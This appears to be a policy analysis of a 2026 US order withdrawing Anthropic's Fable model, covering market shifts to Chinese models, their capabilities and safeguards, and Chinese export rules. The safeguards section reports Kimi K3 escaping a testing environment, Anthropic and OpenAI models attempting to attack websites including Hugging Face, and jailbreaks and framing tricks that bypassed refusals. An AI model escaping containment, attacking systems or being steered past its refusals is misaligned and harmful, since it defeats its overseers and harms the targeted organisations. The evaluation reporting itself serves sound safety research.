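The episode has serious weaknesses as an experiment. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it. The easiest replacement was another Anthropic model. Because the shutdown affected Americans and foreigners equally, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

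### Usage in June

The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. It had more than 5 million developers and over 300 models when Aubakirova and Midha (2025) studied it in *State of AI*. Every day it publishes how many tokens (roughly, word fragments) each model has processed. Its customers can easily switch models, so a rush to Chinese suppliers should show up in these data.

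Total use on OpenRouter changed little. It processed 44.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable's release and 47.1 trillion in the week to 15 June, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*. It processed 46.7 trillion in the week of 22 to 28 June, according to Song (2026), *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*, a report for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily.

*Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post that appeared just after the controls ended, argues that Anthropic lost customers to Z.ai because of the order. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, is a Beijing company that the US government put on the Entity List in January 2025. It released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, in the week after the order. The post's figures are each developer's weekly share of tokens, counting only those that users sent to the models.

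| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google and OpenAI | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Not listed | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points between the week of Fable's release and the end of June, while Z.ai's rose by 6.7. But the five Chinese developers' combined share fell from 66.8 per cent before the release to 65.8 per cent at the end of the month. DeepSeek, Tencent and MiniMax lost a combined 10.5 points over that period, more than Z.ai gained. We can't tell from these shares which customers moved where, but even if all of Anthropic's loss went to Z.ai, it would explain less than half of Z.ai's growth.

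The comparison also starts from a peak. Measured from the week before Fable existed, Anthropic lost only 1.5 points. Anthropic's volume rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens that week to 5.6 trillion in the last week of June, by the blog's count. The blog probably overstates that growth, because its total for all models rose by a third over the month while OpenRouter's published total rose by about 5 per cent.

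The zeros for Z.ai are misleading too. According to the same blog's daily figures, an older Z.ai model, GLM-5.1, processed about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 per cent of the total. The zeros probably appear because Z.ai fell below the cut-off for the weekly list.

In those daily figures, the clearest test of the order's effect, the surge in GLM-5.1 use followed the launch of GLM-5.2 much more closely than it followed the order. GLM-5.1 was available throughout, so customers who had lost Fable and wanted a Chinese coding model could have switched to it immediately. But its use fell to 42 billion tokens on Saturday 13 June and 36 billion on Sunday, and was still only 50 billion on Monday. It jumped to 232 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, although customers may have spent the weekend deciding.

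### Other reasons for the shift

Chinese models had been gaining on OpenRouter for a year before the order. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese developers' share of tokens among the leading companies rose from 15 per cent to 52 per cent in the twelve months to mid-April 2026. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, an analysis by a French business site, found that Chinese models were ahead of American ones nearly every day after about 19 March. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* gives lower figures, peaking at 46 per cent, because counting methods differ. But in every series, most of the rise came before June.

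Codesota's figures imply that the Chinese share was growing by about 3 percentage points a month. At that pace it would have reached about 60 per cent by early July even without any order. JDN found a share of nearly two-thirds in July, which is somewhat above the trend, but the counts differ from one another by much more than that.

Price explains much of the trend. Justin Summerville, an OpenRouter employee, put the Chinese open models at 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than American ones. Codesota estimated that customers paid an average of $7.95 per million tokens for Anthropic's models and $0.30 for DeepSeek's. OpenRouter charges a flat fee of about 5 per cent of what customers spend, so its revenue per token reflects the prices they pay. That figure has fallen by about 60 per cent as customers moved to cheaper models, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026).

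American models had cost much more than Chinese ones for some time, but companies felt the difference more in 2026. American AI firms were moving business customers from flat subscriptions to per-token charges, and Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta had capped staff use or steered staff to cheaper models, NDTV Profit reports. The startup Lindy moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive said saved millions. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default for its engineers and halved its AI costs, Choi reports for the Korean news site OhmyNews. Neither Lindy nor Coinbase cited the order as its reason for switching.

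GLM-5.2 would probably have come out at about the same time without the order, because training a leading model takes longer than four days. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, treats the release as the market's response to the order and dates it to the day after. But OpenRouter recorded no use of the model until 16 June, and Song gives 17 June as the formal launch date. The order did give Z.ai a sales pitch, and the company promoted the model as one that any business could download and run on its own hardware, across borders.

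An earlier Chinese model drew heavy use when no American model had been withdrawn. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus on Thursday 2 April, and by Saturday it was processing more than 1.4 trillion tokens a day, according to *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. GLM-5.2 peaked at about 0.3 trillion a day in its first week, though the blog's count is narrower.

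Much of Qwen's launch traffic came from its free version, which accounted for 4.6 trillion tokens that week, about a quarter of OpenRouter's average weekly volume that spring. Tencent also made a paid model free and then became the most used developer among English-speaking customers, Choi reports. Free use inflates the figures for particular weeks and models, but it cannot explain the whole trend, because JDN calculated that free Chinese models made up only about 10 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic. If Chinese models had 65 per cent of all tokens in July, removing that free use would still leave them with about 61 per cent of the rest.

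Together, these explanations leave little for the order to account for. It may have brought GLM-5.2 customers who would not otherwise have tried it, which would be modest backfill. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the order moved the market from American to Chinese models.

### After the controls ended

The Chinese share did not fall when Fable returned in July, although it should have if the order had caused a temporary switch. In the first week of July, eight of the ten most used models were Chinese. By the middle of the month, two weeks after Fable's return, Chinese models had a record 58 per cent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, according to Fortune (2026).

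Weekly reports in the Chinese press allow a longer comparison, although their country totals include only the nine or ten top-ranked models.

| Week | All models, trillion tokens | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–21 June | About 47 | 18.8 (40%) | 5.8 (12%) |
| 22–28 June | 46.7 | 20.4 (44%) | 4.3 (9%) |
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 (48%) | 21.8 (17%) |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 (50%) | 19.0 (11%) |
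| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 (53%) | – |

The June figures come from Song, the September ones from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the October ones from Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* and the November ones from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In late June nearly half of all tokens went to models outside the ranking, so the popular claim that Chinese models had five times the use of American ones was wrong for the platform as a whole. The American total fell by 1.5 trillion tokens in the last full week of June partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped out of the ranking and its remaining use was no longer counted.

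The American share of the leading models then nearly doubled by September, helped by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna was the second most used model on OpenRouter early that month, whereas OpenAI had no model in the top ten in July. Customers who switch easily to Chinese models can evidently switch back, at least when an American company releases a model they want.

The combined Chinese share did not jump in June, so there was no jump to reverse in July. Its steady rise before and after the order fits a market that was already shifting toward Chinese models. Critics of the order can argue instead that there was no reversal because developers who tried a cheaper model during the ban saw no reason to return.

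### Tokens, money and the rest of the market

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) cautions that the rankings do not cover the whole market or the use of a developer's own service, and that token counts do not measure requests, users or spending. Most large customers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic buy directly or through a big cloud provider. JDN found that OpenAI had never led OpenRouter's monthly ranking, probably for that reason. Developers who use a switching service are probably also more willing to switch than others, so its rankings should overstate how fast the whole market responds to a ban.

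Tokens also differ in what they are worth.

| Developers, four weeks to mid-April 2026 | Share of tokens | Estimated share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.3% | 46.3% |
| OpenAI | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Google | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| Six Chinese developers | 52.3% | 22.2% |

Codesota estimates spending by multiplying each developer's tokens by its average price. On this measure, American companies received more than three-quarters of spending when Chinese companies had more than half the tokens. In Choi's figures for the first week of July, Anthropic had 13.3 per cent of tokens and over half of spending. There is therefore no sign that the order reduced Anthropic's share of revenue, though the two estimates may not use the same method.

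Token counts also inflate the apparent use of wordy models. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a comparison in which GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. A customer who moved a job from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would more than double its recorded use without getting more work done, and would save less money than the price per token suggests.

Chinese developers do not collect all of the spending on their models. When a customer outside China calls an open-weight model, it usually runs on another company's servers, and that company keeps the payment. This also affects influence, because an American business running the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on an American cloud has no Chinese supplier who could cut it off or see its data.

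Downloads are a wider measure, because they include people who run models on their own machines. *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Xinhua figures showing that Chinese developers' open models had passed 10 billion cumulative downloads. Kimi K3 led the ranking on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with 968,000 downloads in early August. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may fetch a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated test fetches the same files every night. Moonshot published K3's weights only in late July, so its popularity cannot be a response to Fable's absence.

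The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 per cent within two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. This rise and Qwen's in April 2026 were both larger than any visible in June, though no American model had been withdrawn at the time of either.

### When the companies cut off China themselves

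American developers had already cut off Chinese customers twice without a government order. In June 2024 OpenAI, which had never officially offered its service in China, told developers there that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu responded within days with free tokens and help moving software to their models. But Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible business customers in China through its own cloud.

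In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, including China, wherever they operated. An executive told the Financial Times that it expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Zhipu again offered to move those customers to its own model at a lower price. When it promoted GLM-5.2 as a model without borders in June 2026, Zhipu had been recruiting customers turned away by American suppliers for two years.

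These cases are closer to textbook backfill than the June order is, because the customers were Chinese, the withdrawals were permanent and domestic sellers competed openly for the business. OpenRouter's figures show no jump in the use of Chinese models after Anthropic's restriction. An American company, xAI, led the platform from September to November 2025, and Chinese models averaged only 11 per cent of its traffic that year. But a Chinese-owned company that lost Claude could have bought directly from Zhipu, and OpenRouter would not have recorded the purchase.

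Both companies presumably thought helping Chinese competitors, or exposing their models to them, was worse than losing the sales. Zhipu gained customers from the withdrawals but lost easy access to the American models its engineers might have studied. Nobody has published an estimate of which effect was larger.

### Allies and the off switch

The order damaged trust abroad more than it damaged sales. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Axios reported uncertainty among allies whose cyber defences had suffered from the loss of the models. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for more predictable suppliers. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded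 the government's powers.

Some of the alternatives that appeared that month were less independent than their makers suggested. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model two days after the order, but built it on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls," according to Lawfare. *Quantitative Analysis* describes Fugu as a small model that coordinates other models, so it would depend on the suppliers of those models.

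Europe, Canada and India had begun paying for their own AI capacity before June 2026. Canada set aside C$2 billion for domestic computing in its 2024 budget, India approved a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion the same year, and the European Union launched its InvestAI plan, with a target of €200 billion, in February 2025. The order of 12 June strengthened the case for these programmes. In India, commercial demand still favours American models. Tata Consultancy Services, one of the country's largest companies, is to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries under a partnership with Anthropic. A similar order covering all of Anthropic's models would cut off nearly all of those employees.

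European users have not turned to a European supplier in large numbers either. The French company Mistral had 0.6 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic over the year to summer 2026 and never reached the monthly top five.

#### How much independence money can buy

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), by two University of Surrey researchers, concludes that other countries could achieve only part of sovereign AI. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for leading models. The cost of training such a model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and a single run is likely to exceed $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity.

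The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, an American site with about 550,000. Europe would also have to import the chips and pay roughly twice the American price for electricity. India focuses on models for its own languages, such as Sarvam, and on using AI in health and education, but still relies on foreign chips and capital. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a CNAS index in which about 70 per cent of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The owner of a national data centre full of Nvidia chips doesn't depend on American cloud companies but still needs American export licences.

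Running a finished model is much cheaper than training one. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can own enough computers to run a capable open-weight model for its ministries and essential services, and it can adapt such a model to a national language for less than $10 million. The model would always be somewhat behind the leading ones. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that it would be good enough for much defensive security work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, but would not match attackers who have the newest models.

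The June order could eventually produce backfill through this affordable version of independence, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A government that fears another American shutdown may well end up running Qwen or Kimi on Nvidia chips. Such a decision could not have shown up in the June usage data, because governments take years to plan and pay for computing centres. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the case with satellite navigation. Washington's ability to deny GPS signals in a crisis was enough to persuade European governments to build Galileo, at great expense and despite decades of alliance. An 18-day interruption could likewise influence spending long after the models came back.

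Users who switch to Chinese open-weight models could also face restrictions. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future models, and in July Washington was reportedly considering limits on the use of Chinese ones. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, urged the administration to keep Chinese models available to American developers. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement defending open models, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign at first. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, and the machines to run them, because a copy on a ministry's own servers will keep working even if a distributor loses the right to supply the model.

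## How the substitute models perform and what rules they follow

Critics of export controls often describe the foreign suppliers who fill the gap as both lower-quality and less regulated, but these descriptions support opposite conclusions. A control has denied the buyer something if the substitute is much weaker, but it may have pushed the buyer beyond oversight if nobody can monitor or withdraw the substitute. Government testers have measured the quality of the main Chinese models in some detail since 2025. "Less regulated" is harder to test because it can refer to the safeguards inside a model, the developer's power over its users, the law of the developer's country or the terms of sale.

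### Hacking ability

Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 because it feared hacking, which is also the area where testers have compared Chinese and American models most closely. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its release that July. Most of the figures below come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The American average of 76 per cent comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

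| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on a simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 |

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Each flaw has 16 milestones on the way to a working attack, and the score is the share of all milestones the model reaches. The simulated network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps.

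The network test overstates what any of these models could do to a well-defended company. The models started with access to the network and faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers had also deliberately left a route to the end. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model with a true success rate of one in four would succeed at most once in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests.

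The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. Paying customers get those models with the filters on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the gap between what an ordinary customer could do with each model is probably smaller than the table suggests.

Kimi K3 was closer to slightly older American models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated two weeks earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent, again without their outer safeguards. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in that report and 24 per cent in the joint assessment, so a difference of a few points between the two reports means little.

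Chinese developers have since begun to limit their models' hacking ability. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, a version trained with that material scored 90.5 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the released version scored 81.0 per cent. The released version failed twice as often. Tencent also reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

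### Ordinary tasks

Most buyers want a model to answer questions, analyse documents or write software. Chinese models match American ones on some of these tasks. The table gives CAISI's scores, in per cent.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 99 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 |
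| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public software | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 |

All four models score so close to full marks in mathematics that the test barely separates them. The gap is widest on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, so developers cannot have trained their models on its questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

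DeepSeek's results follow the same pattern. V4 Pro roughly matched the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI (2026) found larger gaps on tests DeepSeek had left out. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles kept mostly private, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 79 per cent.

To combine its tests, CAISI places each model's ability, a, and each task's difficulty, d, on one scale. The chance that the model solves the task is then

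1 ÷ (1 + 10^((d − a) ÷ 400))

CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time. But if DeepSeek solves a task 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6 per cent of the time, and many customers would not pay much for the difference.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. Commerce Secretary Lutnick welcomed its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, declaring that "American AI dominates". However, CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond.

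Non-government rankings differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. In September 2026 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public set of tests, and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Only three of the 15 models in that ranking were Chinese. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a much wider gap in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Positions also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third on that firm's list in July to ninth by September, after four American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

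A weaker model can still be the better purchase if it costs less for the same work. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 per cent less on average. By the following spring, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven tests. Counting only tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

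These comparisons mostly set Chinese open-weight models against closed American ones, which run only on servers that the developer or its partners control. American companies also publish weights, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron series. In CAISI's November 2025 evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of eight tests and lost only on a hacking test. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country when it came out. A government that wanted a model that nobody else could switch off would therefore have found the Chinese open-weight models better than the American ones.

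### Safeguards inside the model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but early Chinese models were bad at this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports tests with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The American models included the open-weight gpt-oss, so open weights alone probably do not explain the difference.

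Results in 2026 were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks, and none of the public attacks CAISI tried hijacked it. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a software attack without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

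A model that refuses most harmful requests can still be easy to misuse. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4 per cent when they added the same short piece of text to each request.

Ubicloud, a cloud company with a commercial interest in open models, tested two Chinese open-weight models, an American open-weight model and a closed model. It scored each model's safety from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer.

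| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Resisting planted instructions | Protecting personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (American, closed) | 98.5 | 100 | 80.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (American, open) | 98.0 | 99.4 | 75.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Chinese, open) | 98.1 | 99.8 | 74.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese, open) | 84.4 | 59.0 | 62.2 |

Kimi and Nemotron are almost indistinguishable, while the two Chinese models differ widely. The developer's choices therefore seem to matter more than its nationality, at least on well-known tests that developers can prepare for.

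Containment during testing has been a problem in both countries. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI testing environment. Unlike American models from Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer, it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

All these results are for models as their developers released them. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, so a test that uses only prompts may understate how easily the model can be misused. The same is true of gpt-oss and Nemotron.

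### Monitoring, withdrawal and terms of sale

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse that the model fails to refuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group got past the model's refusals by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The group chose an American model even though Chinese ones were available.

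Developers cannot monitor downloaded copies of their models in this way. Hackers like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines and change the models' settings, according to Ding and Anderson. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek could not have noticed those attackers or cut them off unless they used its own service.

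Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence that allows other companies to run the model on their own computers, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence can give a developer grounds to sue, but it doesn't stop a copy from running. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can enforce the kind of terms that come with an American armed drone.

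Developers can still set conditions before releasing a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Z.ai carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August. This gave defenders some warning, but Z.ai could not choose who used the weights once they were public.

Moonshot can monitor customers of its online service just as Anthropic can monitor Claude users, and it can cut them off, but Moonshot is in Beijing. Z.ai also sells its models through Amazon Web Services, where an American company runs the servers. Users are beyond monitoring when a company publishes a model's weights, which both Chinese and American companies do. The American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June 2026, but it could not have recalled gpt-oss, an American model with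 published weights.

### What Chinese law covers

China regulates AI more strictly than the United States in one respect. Companies must submit a security assessment and get official clearance before they offer an AI product to the public, as Ant Group did in 2023 for products based on its Bailing model, according to Business Recorder's *Ant Group wins approval to release AI products to Chinese public*. But the generative AI rules that took effect that August cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a Brazilian company that downloads Qwen.

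The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that the binding Chinese rules also concern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess what their most capable models could do. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released by mid-September 2026. It found published safety test results specific to the model for only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and just nine had such results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, though the leading ones have published safety reports for some of their major models.

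Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies must report serious security incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal duty of public disclosure either, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their recent incidents without one. Z.ai kept a public list of the software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases. Chinese developers are therefore less open about safety than the leading American ones, whose openness is largely voluntary.

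Chinese political censorship reaches foreign users because developers train it into the model. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. A foreign government would get a much less censored model than a Chinese citizen does, unless its people ask questions in Chinese.

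#### Beijing's draft export controls

China is now preparing to control exports of AI itself. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. Companies must already register exports of these technologies while the ministry considers comments. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that passes any one of three thresholds:

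- 10^26 calculations in training, about five times as many as the largest known Chinese training runs
- 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, which only four Chinese models had reached
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", a category of security-sensitive information. If that condition applies to every threshold, fewer models would need a licence.

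The draft would exempt anything already public, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. The ministry also plans automatic licences for open-source development, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model over the internet. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for publishing models and authorising their use abroad, according to a state-linked account cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

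If the rules take effect in this form, Beijing could stop a company from publishing its next leading model but could not recall one already published. Developers may start withholding weights before the rules are final. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, although Ding and Anderson do not establish that the draft was the reason. A government that chose Qwen to escape Washington's control could then find that the newest version is available only through an online service run from China.

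### Who benefits when a user switches

A weaker model could do more harm than a stronger one if nobody monitors it. For a rough comparison, suppose that attackers succeed 65 per cent of the time with a leading American model and 10 per cent of the time with Kimi K3, as in the simulated network. If the American developer stops 85 per cent of attackers before they finish, the two models lead to about the same number of successful attacks. If it stops a larger share, Kimi K3 leads to more successful attacks. Nobody has published the share of attackers that developers actually stop.

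Attackers can download Kimi K3 whether or not the US government restricts Claude. Well-informed attackers will use whichever model works best for them, so taking away the American one cannot help them. The control backfires only with attackers who would have used the American service and been caught by the company, like the group Anthropic detected in 2025. It hinders other attackers by leaving them with a weaker Chinese model, provided that foreign buyers have really lost access to the American one.

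Most customers are not attackers. A company that moves routine coding to GLM-5.2 may lose little quality, so the control denies almost nothing to a company that poses no threat. Washington also loses the power to cut that company off, and the company may get a model that is easier to hijack.

A weaker model hurts network defenders most, because they need to find flaws before attackers do. Open-weight models can also help defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face relied partly on such models to defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to break in, The Decoder reports.

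## Whether the controls have held back Chinese AI

There is a gain to weigh against the lost sales and influence only if the controls have slowed Chinese AI. The controls affect AI models only by limiting access to chips, so computing power is the place to start.

### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies get computing power by buying Chinese chips, importing foreign ones legally, buying smuggled ones, and renting time on chips in other countries. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Legal imports supplied about 460,000 of the total and smuggled chips about 450,000. Chinese-made chips and rented capacity supplied the rest.

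A companion ChinaTalk article also arrived at 2.8 million, starting from the work that Chinese AI systems do. The match offers limited reassurance because the second figure assumes that a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment. The article gives a range of 10 to 30 per cent for that share, which would put the figure anywhere from 5.6 million to 1.9 million.

Estimates from later in 2026 are higher. In the table, some totals follow from the shares that the researchers published.

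| Estimate | Date | Total, H100-equivalents | Smuggled | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | About 2 million | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Not counted |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | About 450,000 | Over a third |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 4.6 million | About a fifth | About 1 million |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | About 6 million | Not given | About 1.2 million |

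The Institute for Progress study's totals come from a Russian summary on ServerNews, and its smuggling share comes from the Hindustan Times article *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training at about 16 to 1. This is larger than the sevenfold gap in computing power located in each country, perhaps because many of China's chips are better suited to inference. China's individual sites are also small. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

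### Smuggled and rented American chips

Smuggled and rented chips make up about two-fifths of China's computing power, or roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Institute for Progress figures. That is more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. So many of the chips that have replaced the withheld Nvidia chips are also made by Nvidia. This leakage weakens the controls, but it is not backfill and brings Huawei no customers.

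The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found public allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, most of them in two cases that no court has decided. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. American officials have confirmed a criminal investigation. To allow for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that investigators find between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggled chips, and this wide guess accounts for much of the range in the table. Trade records offer some support for the smuggling figures, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only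 $0.6 billion of exports to China.

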